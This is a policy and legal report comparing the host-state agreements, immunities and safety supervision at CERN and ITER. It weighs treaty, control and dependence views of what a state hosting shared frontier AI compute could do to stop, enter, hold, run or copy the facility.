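# What host states gain from CERN and ITER, and whether hosting frontier AI compute would give custody of it

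## How CERN and ITER are owned, governed and sited

CERN is a particle physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, just outside Geneva. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France, next to the French nuclear research centre of Cadarache. Each belongs to an international organization that states created by treaty and pay for together. CERN has about 25 member states, nearly all of them European. ITER has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Neither organization has any territory, so each facility stands on the territory of one or more states, called host states, and depends on them for electricity, roads and police.

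How much control hosting gives a state matters to the other members, who have paid for most of what is on the site. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because people who want states to build the most capable AI systems jointly often cite CERN or ITER as the model. Such a project would need frontier AI compute (the data centres, chips and power that train and run the most capable models), and someone would have to host it.

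### CERN: one state, one vote

European governments opened the CERN Convention for signature in Paris in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. As amended, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971) limits the laboratory to pure research. CERN must do no work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

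The Council governs CERN, and each member state sends at most two delegates. Each state has one vote, regardless of how much it contributes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, while larger ones, such as a major new programme, the scale of contributions or the choice of a Director-General, need two-thirds of all member states. Admitting a new member requires unanimity. A state that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote unless the Council makes an exception. The host states, France and Switzerland, therefore have one vote each and no veto that other members lack.

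Every three years the CERN Council sets a scale of contributions based on each state's average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics exist. It may cap what any one state pays towards a programme and may adjust a contribution for special circumstances, low income per head in particular. The formula does not take into account where the laboratory is, and Germany, which hosts none of the machines, pays the largest share.

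The Director-General is CERN's chief executive and legal representative. The Council appoints the Director-General by a two-thirds majority and can dismiss them by the same majority. CERN's *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention* requires the Director-General to submit detailed estimates of income and spending to the Council for approval each year. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government, and the member states undertake not to try to influence them. These rules apply equally to the host states, so French and Swiss ministers have no authority to give orders inside CERN.

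CERN's original site was entirely in Switzerland, at Meyrin in the canton of Geneva. In 1965 CERN and France agreed to extend it across the border, where there was room for a new machine, the Intersecting Storage Rings. CERN added a second campus at Prévessin, in France, in the 1970s. Most of the 27-kilometre tunnel of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator, runs under France, but the headquarters remain in Geneva.

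The CERN Convention contains little about host states. Article IX leaves the "special relations" between CERN and the states where it builds to separate agreements with each of them, which also cover privileges and immunities. The Council may move the seat from Geneva to the place of another CERN laboratory if two-thirds of all the members agree. Any member, including a host, may withdraw by written notice, with effect from the end of the following financial year, subject to any minimum period it has accepted for a particular programme. France could therefore in principle leave CERN even though most of CERN's largest machine is under French territory.

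### ITER: a host state and a host party

The seven members signed the ITER Agreement at the Élysée Palace in Paris on 21 November 2006. According to *Nations Sign Nuclear Fusion Reactor Pact* (2006), the French president, Jacques Chirac, and the president of the European Commission, José Manuel Barroso, hosted the ceremony together. The treaty's text, which accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), also names two hosts, France as the "Host State" and Euratom as the "Host Party". Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is the body through which EU member states act together on nuclear matters. It is legally distinct from the EU but shares its institutions.

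The arrangement exists because France is not itself a member of ITER. European countries had pooled their fusion research in Euratom, and Euratom joined the project on behalf of all of them. Under the Euratom treaty, the Commission concludes such agreements, which then bind the member states. So when ministers chose the French site over a Japanese one in 2005, the other six members needed Euratom, their treaty partner, to promise them a site. Euratom in turn needed France to provide what only a state with territory can, including nuclear licensing and policing.

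As ITER's host party, Euratom must provide the land free of charge and bring water, electricity and drainage to the site boundary. The grid connection must deliver up to 500 megawatts in pulses and 120 megawatts continuously, and the cooling supply must remove 450 megawatts of heat on average. Euratom must also ensure that the roads from the port of Marseille can carry the heaviest components, and set up an international school for the children of staff. It may designate another body to do this work, but the obligation stays with Euratom.

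The ITER Council directs the project and normally meets twice a year, with up to four representatives from each member. It must be unanimous to appoint the Director-General, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit a new member. On most other questions, including the annual budget, it seeks consensus and, if that fails, holds a vote weighted to reflect each member's contribution. This weighting is the opposite of CERN's rule and favours Europe.

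Europe has one further advantage in the Council, because decisions on health, safety, licensing and environmental protection require the host party's concurrence. Euratom holds that veto, and France has no seat of its own. But Article 14 of the agreement requires the ITER Organization to observe French law in those same fields, especially nuclear safety and radiation protection. ITER's Director-General and staff, like CERN's, take no instructions from governments, but the clause establishing their independence applies "without prejudice to Article 14".

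The ITER Organization, based at the site, designs and assembles the reactor and will operate it. ITER (2026) lists Pietro Barabaschi as Director-General, with one deputy for corporate matters and one for science and technology. The Director-General serves a five-year term, which the Council may extend once by up to five years. He or she is responsible for safety and for obtaining the permits to build and run the reactor, together with the French state where necessary.

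Euratom pays five-elevenths of ITER's construction cost, about 45%, and each of the other six members pays one-eleventh, about 9%. Once the machine operates, Japan and the United States will each pay 13% and the other four members 10% each, leaving Euratom about a third. According to ITER's members' page, nine-tenths of contributions are made in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings. Each member buys and delivers its share through a domestic agency with its own staff and budget, which contracts directly with industry. Europe's agency is Fusion for Energy (F4E), in Barcelona. When the Council of the European Union (2007) created it, one reason it gave for acting quickly was that Euratom, as host party, would bear the largest share of the contributions and have to prepare the site.

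Euratom, the host party, has no right to withdraw from ITER. Any other party has been free to give notice since October 2017, ten years after the agreement came into force, though one that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. CERN's Council can end the membership of a state that fails to meet its obligations, but the ITER agreement has no article on expelling a member. This has been awkward for Europe, since Russia still had a role in the project in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026).

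The two treaties also differ on how members settle disputes. If the CERN Council cannot settle a dispute between members, they take it to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method. ITER's members have consultation and mediation, and after that only procedures that both sides accept. If the other six members thought Euratom had broken its promises about the site, the agreement would not let them take it to court without its consent.

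France becomes solely responsible for the ITER machine only when the project ends. After experiments finish, the ITER Organization has up to five years to put the facilities into a condition agreed with France, and then hands them over with a fund for dismantling them. By then the machine will be radioactive and of little use to anyone, so it will be more a liability than an asset.

### Where the projects stand in late 2026

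On 29 June 2026 CERN ended the LHC's last run in its present form and began Long Shutdown 3, the most extensive work on its accelerators since it built the collider. Thousands of specialists from CERN and partner institutes will work on the shutdown, and crews are already removing 1.2 kilometres of the machine to make room for new equipment. The upgraded collider, the High-Luminosity LHC, should start in 2030 and produce collisions at up to ten times the rate of the original design.

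ITER is still under construction. Its core is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped steel chamber in which magnets confine a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The aim is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, though the plant will not generate electricity. The chamber consists of nine sectors, five from Europe and four from South Korea. The last European sector reached the site in the autumn, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Each sector is built into a module, and on 25 and 26 November crews lowered the seventh of the nine modules into the pit. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the project is about six months ahead of its current schedule and that the last two modules are due in the spring of 2027. Crews will then weld the sectors into one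 sealed vessel.

ITER's members first planned to switch the machine on in 2018, and in 2016 the Council moved the date to 2025. Under the plan of June 2024, which World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) summarizes, fusion operation with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, begins in 2035. The ITER Agreement lasts 35 years, to 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the machine down, or fewer if France agrees. Without an extension, ITER would have roughly two years of fusion experiments. The Council can add up to ten years, but only by a unanimous decision at least six years before the agreement expires, so any member could deny the reactor enough operating time to justify its cost.

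Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's share of ITER's cost at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion above the earlier estimate. Trade reports still give €22 billion for the entire project, which is less than the auditors' figure for Europe alone. Totals for ITER are somewhat unreliable in any case, because members who contribute components do not all count the cost in the same way.

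### Custody and its five powers

The rules on who owns the two facilities and who votes on them do not settle what the people nearest the machine could do in a dispute, with or without a right to do it. This report uses "custody" to mean the practical ability to stop, enter, hold, run or copy a facility or its contents, whoever owns it. These are five separate powers, and an ordinary university chemistry laboratory in rented rooms has examples of each.

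- **Stop:** the electricity company cuts the supply, and the experiments end.
- **Enter:** a fire inspector walks in and looks round, whether or not the professor is pleased.
- **Hold:** the landlord changes the locks and keeps the instruments inside.
- **Run:** a technician who knows the equipment gets results out of it the next morning.
- **Copy:** a student photographs the notebooks and leaves with the contents, and nothing is missing from the shelf.

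Different people can have different powers over a laboratory. A landlord who changes the locks probably cannot work the instruments, and the electricity company can stop everything without entering the building. The owner can also recover from some uses of these powers more easily than others, since electricity can be restored and locks changed again, but the copying of a photographed notebook cannot be undone.

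A host that copied everything at CERN or ITER would gain little that its partners did not already have. CERN has to publish its results, and for fusion research, ITER's members receive royalty-free licences to the intellectual property that the organization generates. Copying a trained AI model would give a host much more, because the model's value lies in its weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of those and enough chips can run the model somewhere else.

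## Three views of what hosting gives a state

Lawyers, political scientists and writers on computing power have given different accounts of what a government gains from hosting a jointly owned facility. On the treaty view, host agreements leave the host with money and prestige but no control. On the control view, whoever holds the land, power supply, licence and police decides in a crisis, whatever the treaty says. On the dependence view, host and partners need each other, so the host has limited leverage and pays for it. Most of these writers were not writing about CERN or ITER, so each view, as applied to the two laboratories, is at least partly a reconstruction.

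### The treaty view

CERN's lawyers come closest to stating this view. Gröniger-Voss (2007) wrote in *CERN An Intergovernmental Organization* that the aim of CERN's legal status is to let the laboratory work without interference from individual member states. The two most important protections are immunity from jurisdiction and inviolability. Immunity from jurisdiction means that national courts may not hear cases against an international organization unless it agrees. CERN's immunity extends to enforcement, so a creditor could not send bailiffs to collect a debt. Inviolability means that national authorities may not enter an organization's premises without its consent, so police who want to search an office at CERN have to ask the Director-General.

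CERN also makes many of the rules that a government would otherwise make for a large employer. *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* (Favre, 2017) lists its staff, financial, procurement and safety rules, along with a health insurance scheme and a pension fund that replace national social security. A labour ministry can usually put pressure on a company through rules like these, but France and Switzerland gave up most of that influence at CERN. Their formal say is the one vote each has on the Council.

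Hosts have good reason to accept this, because other governments would be reluctant to pay for a machine that a neighbour could command. The host's restraint therefore helps attract their money. At first, only France and Switzerland had formally granted CERN its immunities. When a protocol extended them to other members, CERN denied that it operated in a "legal vacuum", because the protocol requires it to settle disputes by other means. Staff, for example, take their claims to the International Labour Organization's tribunal. A host therefore cannot easily argue that it must step in because nobody else will hear a complaint.

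In return, the host gets business and standing. Research Professional News' *How the latest additions to Europe's mega-facilities roadmap secured their coveted status* describes large facilities as sources of prestige, income and sometimes Nobel prizes for their host nations. CERN brings its hosts less income than it might because it buys goods free of tax and its staff pay no national income tax on their salaries. Gröniger-Voss attributes these exemptions to the principle that no individual member should profit financially from the organization. Similarly, under CERN's convention, any surplus left when a research programme closes goes to the participating states in proportion to what they paid, subject to any agreement with the states where the work took place.

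Neither lawyer claims that these rules would survive a serious quarrel with a host, or that a host gains only money and prestige. This report infers both conclusions from their accounts. Gröniger-Voss also describes a looser practice than the rules suggest. CERN respects the host states' safety standards, although their procedures do not apply directly, and stays in permanent contact with host officials to prevent legal and practical problems.

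The treaty view fits ITER less well. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires ITER to obey French law on safety, licensing and the environment despite its immunities. At ITER, the treaty view can therefore apply only outside those fields.

### The control view

The best-known academic source for the control view is Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), an article about war and peace. Mearsheimer defined institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and argued that they have very little influence on what states do. An organization may have a budget, a staff and a building, but no higher authority enforces the rules on its members. "States themselves must choose to obey the rules they created," Mearsheimer wrote. Realists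 such as Mearsheimer also assume that governments can never be sure of each other's intentions, which may change quickly. A government may sign a host agreement sincerely, but the other members will still know little about how its successors will behave thirty years later, when the machine is running.

Krasner's *Sovereignty* makes the compatible argument that rulers want above all to stay in power, so norms can last a long time even though rulers frequently violate them. For a laboratory, this would mean that the host government respects inviolability in ordinary years, but members can infer little from that about what it would do when its survival is at stake.

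Realism supports only part of the control view, however. Mearsheimer claims that institutions reflect the distribution of power among states. A small host with powerful partners does not become powerful by owning the site. One of Krasner's norms is that outsiders should not exercise authority on a state's territory, and stronger states have broken that one too. A consistent realist would expect a great power to get its way at a facility it hosts, and perhaps also at one that a weaker state hosts.

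The claim that location itself gives control comes from writing on AI. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that chips are physical objects which only one party can use at a time. Whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, and can expel hackers after discovering them. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold because people can copy them. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins apply this to states in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, arguing that a government can more easily impose rules on AI if it has computing capacity on its territory, because it can require checks at the data centre, whereas enforcing its laws abroad will meet resistance from other states. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* cites a count that found only 33 countries had cloud data centres with AI chips, and 24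 of those had equipment for training models.

Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* states most bluntly that whoever controls the underlying computing power can disregard rules "precisely when they matter most" if the other parties have no fallback. The institute recommends that states without their own AI industry pool some computing capacity so that their commitments carry weight. It does not discuss which of them would house the pool, although by its own reasoning that state could disregard the rules.

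None of these authors applies the argument to CERN or ITER, but it is easy to see how it would apply. Host-state officials can withhold electricity, road access and residence permits without entering either site. The CERN Convention obliges members to help scientists move between countries, but that duty does not override national laws on entry, residence and departure. According to Gröniger-Voss, France and Switzerland issue documents to everyone who takes part in CERN's work. On the control view, the important fact is that a French or Swiss office issues them.

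There are two serious objections. The first comes from Keohane and Martin (1995), who asked in reply to Mearsheimer why major states would keep putting resources into institutions that don't matter. The same question applies to governments that spend billions on a machine in another country. Unless they are all naive, they must think that the agreement gives them some protection, or that the host has other reasons to behave.

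The other objection is specific to computing. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment. The US government can assert authority over those companies wherever they work. Several governments may therefore claim authority over the same data centre, and Richardson and colleagues argue that which one controls it depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Their estimate is rough and based on public records, and they could not identify an operator for about half the projects. Even so, it shows that the staff of a data centre may follow the orders of a state other than the host.

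### The dependence view

The dependence view has no single author. For ITER, the closest source is Åberg's *The ways and means of ITER* (2021), a history of the early negotiations. Åberg explains the project's awkward organization by reciprocity, the requirement that every party gain something and that the gains be as equal as possible. Because members contribute mostly components instead of money, the central organization is weak, and different members often make the same kind of part so that each learns how to make it. An ITER manager told Åberg that no experienced project manager would choose to build a reactor this way.

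Åberg describes how compromise kept the project alive. The point about the host's leverage is an inference, but a fairly direct one. When members deliver parts over many years, each can withhold its next delivery if another breaks the bargain. If several members know how to make the same part, the host has no monopoly on that skill. A host that seized an unfinished machine would have the expensive building but no means of completing the machine.

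ITER's partners are similarly constrained in how they can treat each other. According to Monocle's *Iter, the nuclear-fusion project proving that multilateral collaboration still works*, expelling Russia after its invasion of Ukraine was never an option, partly because Russia was making crucial components. The host needs every member's parts, so it is probably constrained in the same way.

A host may also have made large concessions to get the site. Varandas, in *Main aspects and lessons from the ITER*, lists those that Europe made to Japan, including the first directorship and some of Europe's own spending. Such a host has less to gain from asserting itself than its location suggests, because it would lose the benefits for which it made those concessions.

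Brookings (2026) takes a related view of AI. It finds choke points at every stage of the technology, from minerals and energy to chips, networks and skilled people, and recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries rely on allies and spread their risks instead of trying to own everything. Sastry and colleagues otherwise support the control view, but their work gives a reason to take this one seriously, because a small number of firms dominate key steps in making AI chips. A host that fell out with those firms' governments could keep the chips it had but might struggle to replace them.

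The dependence view is weakest on timing. Partners apply pressure through annual budgets and deliveries that take years, while a host can cut off the electricity in an afternoon. The prospect of an idle building in five years may not deter a host that wants only a delay or a concession at next week's meeting.

### Where the views part

The three views are partly about different powers. CERN's legal protections mainly affect who may enter. Possession of the site mainly affects who can stop or hold the facility, while the partners' money, parts and experts mainly affect who can run it. A host could therefore be weak in one respect and strong in another. But the views lead to different expectations on four questions.

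| Question | Treaty view | Control view | Dependence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does legal protection hold when tested? | Yes, even against the host's interests | Only while little is at stake | Usually, because a breach would cost the host its partners |
| Can the host lawfully stop the work? | No, apart from narrow exceptions | Yes, and it could do so unlawfully too | Sometimes, but it would share the loss |
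| Do economic gains bring influence? | No, they are ordinary business | They help if they leave local people able to run the site | They give the host something to lose |
| Is the facility worth anything without the partners? | The law protects it either way | Yes, at least as a bargaining counter | Very little |

A long period without intrusions is poor evidence on legal protection, because all three views predict it when the host has no reason to intrude. Cases in which the host gave something up by complying are more informative. The Swiss ruling in *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* that CERN had absolute immunity from Swiss courts supports the treaty view, but only modestly, because a claim by a group of companies puts little pressure on a government. The judges based the immunity on Switzerland's agreement with CERN rather than on CERN's international character, so the protection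 depends on a promise by the host. A forced entry or a seizure of equipment would be strong evidence against the treaty view. So would a host getting what it wanted outside the site, for instance by arresting a scientist at home. Distinguishing the treaty view from the dependence view requires knowing why a host complied, and official records seldom show that.

A host that lawfully stops work breaks no promise and gives its partners little ground for retaliation. The ITER Agreement can end early only if all the parties agree, so France cannot close the project on its own, but it might be able to refuse a permit. There would be good evidence for the control view if the law let an authority halt the work, the authority had done so, and the organization had obeyed. The evidence would be weaker if the authority were independent of ministers and decided on technical grounds, since a government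 cannot bargain with a power it does not direct. If the other members could overrule the authority, that would support the treaty view.

Contract figures alone cannot show whether a host has influence. A host's firms may win work because they are nearby, because they are good, or because their government has influence over the purchasing, and only the last has much to do with control. *Procurement in Big Science Centres* (Bastianin and Del Bo, 2019) shows one way to separate these explanations, by comparing how far a firm's technology and CERN's purchasing rules affect its chance of an order. Better evidence of influence would be decisions that favoured the host against the wishes of members who paid more. If a host earned a great deal but was regularly outvoted, that would be evidence against influence. The kind of work also matters, because residents who operate the control room may give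 the state the ability to run the machine, while office cleaning brings only income.

A facility's value to the host without its partners depends partly on how complete it is. An unfinished reactor with missing components would be useless to a host acting alone, but a completed machine with local operators and spare parts might run for some time. The case for the dependence view would be stronger if work stopped whenever a member withheld money or parts, and weaker if the host quickly replaced them. A machine the host cannot run may still be valuable to it if the other members badly want it back. The dependence view fits AI computing less well, because installed chips and copied models keep working after the partners leave.

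## How far host-state law reaches onto the two sites

CERN and its host governments describe the law on its site in ways that seem to conflict. Roy (2007), a CERN safety official, wrote in the slides *Licensing procedure for LHC* that "National laws are not applicable." But the Swiss Federal Council's *Agreements with France and CERN on the law applicable to companies active* (2012) states that Swiss law applies on the Swiss part of the site and French law on the French part.

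French or Swiss law applies to CERN's site and to most of what people do there, so a theft in a CERN car park is a crime, as it would be anywhere else in those countries. But the two states have given up most of their means of enforcing the law against CERN itself, and in fields such as safety CERN writes its own rules, using European directives and national laws as models. The details are in a handful of agreements that CERN and the two states have signed since 1955.

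### What Switzerland and France promised CERN

Switzerland granted CERN legal protections first, because the original site was entirely Swiss. Under Article 3 of the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), CERN's land and premises are inviolable, and no Swiss official may enter without the express consent of the Director-General or an authorized representative. Article 4 extends this protection to CERN's archives and every document it owns or holds. Article 6 bars all legal action against CERN unless the CERN Council, or someone it has delegated, formally waives the immunity. It also protects CERN's property from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other seizure or interference by a public authority, wherever the property is and whoever has it. For example, a Swiss bailiff could not seize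 a CERN magnet at a supplier's workshop.

Of the five powers that make up custody, these clauses deal mainly with entering, holding and copying, and much less with stopping the machines. The agreement's 31 articles contain no promise to supply CERN with electricity or water, although CERN could argue that deliberately cutting off either supply was a forbidden interference with its property.

France made similar promises in September 1965, when CERN expanded across the border. Monteil (1966), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, summarized them for the French Senate as inviolability (Article 3), immunity from jurisdiction (Article 6) and protection from seizure (Article 8). Article 4 obliges France to protect the site and keep order there, although its police may not enter uninvited. In return, CERN agreed not to shelter anyone wanted by the courts. Switzerland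 obtained the same commitment in an exchange of letters.

France and CERN revised their agreement in 1972, when CERN was about to build most of a much larger accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron, on French soil. In *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, Taittinger (1972) told the Senate that CERN had asked for a legal status that applied throughout France, not only on the plot it rented. Article II of the revised agreement gives CERN the right to make internal rules for its whole site, to create the conditions it needs to function. The Director-General exercises part of this power by adopting and amending administrative circulars, which CERN includes in its list of legal texts.

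The hosts narrowed CERN's inviolability in the same period. The 1972 text limits it in France to premises, enclosed land and underground installations, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Échange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973) applied the same limit in Switzerland. CERN was then acquiring 411 hectares in France and asking Switzerland for 70 more, for a machine about 40 metres underground. If inviolability had covered all this land, police would have needed the Director-General's permission to cross open ground above a buried tunnel. The tunnels stayed protected, which now matters a good deal for the LHC.

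CERN also leases land from both hosts, and Taittinger described the rent on the first 40 hectares in France as symbolic. For the 1971 extension, the French parliament authorized an exceptional procedure to get the land in time, and the government declared the purchase to be in the public interest. If CERN were dissolved, Switzerland would be responsible for winding it up but would have to respect France's special rights under the French lease, some of which give France priority. CERN also needs Swiss consent to transfer the French lease or the buildings on that land, though Switzerland may refuse only for an important reason.

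### Two hosts inside one fence

The border between France and Switzerland runs through CERN's site. The Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), which the two states signed on the same day as the French agreement with CERN, generally limits each state's authorities to their own side but makes an exception for urgent cases. If someone steals equipment from a workshop in the French part and runs into the Swiss part, French officers may follow, arrest the suspect and seize the stolen goods. They must then hand both over to Swiss officers, who can hold the suspect for 48 hours while France prepares an extradition request. Officers on the other state's side may use their weapons only in self-defence.

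The Director-General may also ask either state's police to protect the site or restore order, and in an emergency they too may cross the border. The 1965 convention lets French officials use the Swiss entrance, because the gate on the French side was to stay shut except in specified cases.

None of this gives either host a new right against CERN. Article III requires officers who cross the border to respect the rights that both states have granted the organization, so a French detective with good grounds for entering the Swiss part would still need the Director-General's consent to be on the site. The convention also makes it harder for one host to take over the laboratory. A French government that occupied everything on its own side would still lack the Swiss part of the LHC ring, and its officers would have no right under the convention to seize it. France would also be breaking its commitments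 to Switzerland as well as to CERN, which gives the dependence view some support.

The 1965 exception covered police but not firefighters or ambulance crews. A bill before the French Senate described this as a gap in the legal framework. The two hosts and CERN closed it with the United Nations' *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016), which came into force in August 2017. The French National Assembly described the accompanying change to the 1965 convention as a second exception to each state's sovereignty over its territory. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs said faster help was also in Switzerland's interest, because a host state has some responsibility for CERN's security.

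Article 3 of the 2016 agreement matters most for inviolability. Host-state emergency crews may enter on their own initiative after a serious accident, a fire or a similar event that needs immediate action and endangers people or the security of a host. The Director-General's consent is then "considered to have been given." CERN normally commands the operation, but a host takes over if it considers that the emergency endangers its security, if CERN cannot cope, or if the host gives some other reason and notifies CERN without delay. The agreement does not list these other reasons. The host must consult CERN about its methods and take CERN's opinion into account, particularly on possible damage to the installations.

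This is a change from 1955, when Switzerland promised to wait for express consent before entering and made no exception for fires. The new exception is still narrow, since it applies only in an emergency and admits rescue crews but not prosecutors. After a bad accident, however, a host could lawfully be in charge of part of the site for as long as the rescue operation lasted.

### A 430-million-franc claim that Swiss courts would not hear

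*Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* is the clearest judicial test of CERN's immunity. In 1983 CERN hired the Groupement Fougerolle, a consortium of five companies, to dig the tunnel for its Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP), partly under France and partly under Switzerland. Under the contract, disputes went to arbitrators instead of courts. The consortium started arbitration in 1986, seeking another 430 million Swiss francs, which it considered a fair adjustment for the extra cost of the work. In December 1991 the arbitrators awarded it 45 million for the expense of speeding up construction.

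The consortium asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to annul the award. CERN replied that no national court could hear the case. On 21 December 1992 the judges agreed and found the appeal inadmissible, so they did not decide whether the arbitrators had treated the companies fairly.

The Swiss judges reasoned first that a state has immunity in foreign courts because it is a state, whereas an international organization has it only if a treaty or similar instrument grants it. Article 6 of the 1955 agreement grants CERN immunity from every form of legal process. Courts in many countries will judge a foreign state's commercial dealings but not its acts as a government. The judges held that this distinction does not apply to international organizations, so it did not matter that hiring someone to dig a tunnel is an ordinary commercial transaction.

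The court called CERN's immunity absolute, but said that in exchange Article 24 of the agreement obliges CERN to provide a satisfactory way of settling contract disputes and other private claims. The judges noted that organizations like CERN generally regard arbitration as the only suitable method and think that waiving immunity, except in rare cases, would conflict with their independence. A contractor can therefore take a dispute to arbitration but cannot challenge the result in the Swiss courts.

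CERN has less protection from the courts of some of its other members. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the European Organization for Nuclear* (2004) covers only its official activities, with exceptions for road accidents, counterclaims and the enforcement of certain arbitration awards. France and Switzerland did not join the protocol, because their own agreements with CERN remained valid, and those agreements prevail where they conflict with it. In this respect the hosts have given up more than their partners, as the treaty view predicts. In Fougerolle, one host's highest court took that concession seriously when a great deal of money was at stake.

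Immunity does not protect everything that CERN needs from a host. A laboratory that wants more land has to rely on decisions its host makes under ordinary national law, and the host's courts can review those decisions. A French case decided on 25 July 1986, reported as *Girod de l'Ain and Others* (1990), concerned a French decree that declared the acquisition of land for CERN to be urgent and in the public interest. Because the decree was an act of the French state, the challengers could contest the project without suing CERN. The issues included whether the extension required changes to CERN's agreements with France, and whether the studies of its environmental impact were adequate. The date and the description fit LEP, which CERN completed in 1989, so the case does not seem to have done the project much harm.

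### Safety supervision without an operating licence

Particle beams make the equipment around them radioactive, so the host states have an obvious reason to want to know what CERN is doing. Until November 2010, CERN had separate safety agreements with France and Switzerland, and different rules applied to the French and Swiss parts of a single machine. The three parties then signed one agreement for the whole site. *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), published by ASN, then the French nuclear safety authority, described it as the first common legal basis on which both countries could supervise CERN. ASN's chairman signed the agreement for the French government.

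Neither host licenses CERN's accelerators under this agreement. The draft that CERN (2010) put to its Council for approval gives the organization the main responsibility for safety and has it write its own rules. The French and Swiss authorities then certify the rules by confirming in writing that they protect people as well as national regulations would. The authorities must take CERN's operating needs into account. The articles on this procedure do not require CERN to wait for the certificate before running a machine.

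The three parties meet at least twice a year. Inspectors agree the dates and programme of their site visits with CERN beforehand, and arrange extra visits if needed. After each visit they send a letter with any observations or requests, and CERN must respond. If a disagreement about ordinary safety persists, it goes to the president of the CERN Council, who can try to broker a settlement or refer the matter to the full Council. After that, a single arbitrator, rather than either regulator, makes the final decision under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague.

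The host states' authorities do have some powers that affect CERN's daily work. CERN needs their permits to import or export radioactive material, and they accredit the service that measures workers' radiation doses. They also have a say in where radioactive waste goes. France and Switzerland have to dispose of it, and CERN must aim to divide it fairly between them by quantity, radioactivity and toxicity. A host state could hinder CERN's work without entering the tunnel by being slow to issue permits or take waste.

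Article 10 of the agreement matters more in a crisis. It preserves each host's right to take appropriate measures for its own security, which "may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities." On paper, the Director-General could refuse such a request. But the request is only an example of the measures a host may take, so the article does not rule out stronger ones.

### ITER's narrower protection

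ITER's legal position begins much like CERN's. Article 12 of the ITER Agreement grants the organization and its property the privileges and immunities it needs to carry out its functions on each member's territory. It also requires a headquarters agreement with France, signed in November 2007. A companion agreement on privileges and immunities protects ITER's premises and archives.

The large difference between the two sites is that ITER has to follow French safety and licensing law, while CERN has to show that its own safety rules are as good as French and Swiss ones. ITER's duty comes from Article 14, and Article 12 does not limit it. An arbitrator can eventually settle a disagreement between CERN and a regulator, but when ITER applies for a nuclear permit, it is in much the same position as any other operator in France.

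Unlike CERN, ITER also stands entirely in one country, so no neighbouring government has its own police on part of the site. At CERN, France and Switzerland each control only part of the machine and have made promises to each other about the rest.

### When a host's own officials decide

CERN has no court that can overrule a Swiss judge and no force that could keep out the French police. Its immunity depends on national officials, since judges have to dismiss claims against it and police have to ask before entering. This is the weakest point of the treaty view, because the state that promises immunity also employs nearly everyone who has to uphold it. In Switzerland, Article 27 of the Federal Council's 1955 agreement with CERN makes the foreign ministry responsible for carrying out the Swiss side.

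If Swiss officials refused, CERN would first have to negotiate. It could then take the dispute to a tribunal under Article 28. The Swiss government and CERN each name one member, and those two choose a president. If they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses one. Monteil's summary of the original French agreement also mentions arbitration, in Article 20. Neither host can therefore claim to be the sole judge of what it promised.

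The 1955 Swiss agreement, however, does not cover a state's failure to appoint its arbitrator or make the award final and binding. The 2004 protocol does both. If a state fails to appoint its arbitrator, the other side can go to the president of the International Court after two months. But France and Switzerland did not join the protocol, so CERN cannot rely on these provisions in a dispute with either of them.

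A more serious difficulty is that arbitration is slow. The Fougerolle arbitration took five years to settle a dispute about construction costs. A tribunal might eventually find that the police had no right to enter a control room, but it could not get them out the same day, and the agreement does not provide for emergency orders. CERN's real protection in the short term would be the reaction of its other member states, which depends more on politics than on the agreement.

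A host might be able to intervene at CERN without breaking its agreements, because they contain security exceptions. Article 26 of the 1955 agreement preserves the Swiss government's right to take every useful precaution for Switzerland's security. The government must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances permit so that they can agree how to protect CERN's interests, but it does not have to wait for CERN's approval. Article XXII of the revised French agreement contains a similar exception. Article V of the 1965 convention between the hosts goes further. Under it, their civil or military authorities take whatever measures they themselves judge necessary for national security. CERN could still ask a tribunal to find that a host had abused these clauses, but arbitrators would probably be reluctant to rule that a government had misjudged a threat to its own country.

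These exceptions are the best evidence in CERN's legal texts for the control view. The hosts kept these old treaty terms deliberately, since they repeated them in the 2010 safety agreement and the 2016 emergency agreement. CERN's other members accepted much the same principle for themselves in the 2004 protocol, which suggests that few governments would host or join such an organization without it.

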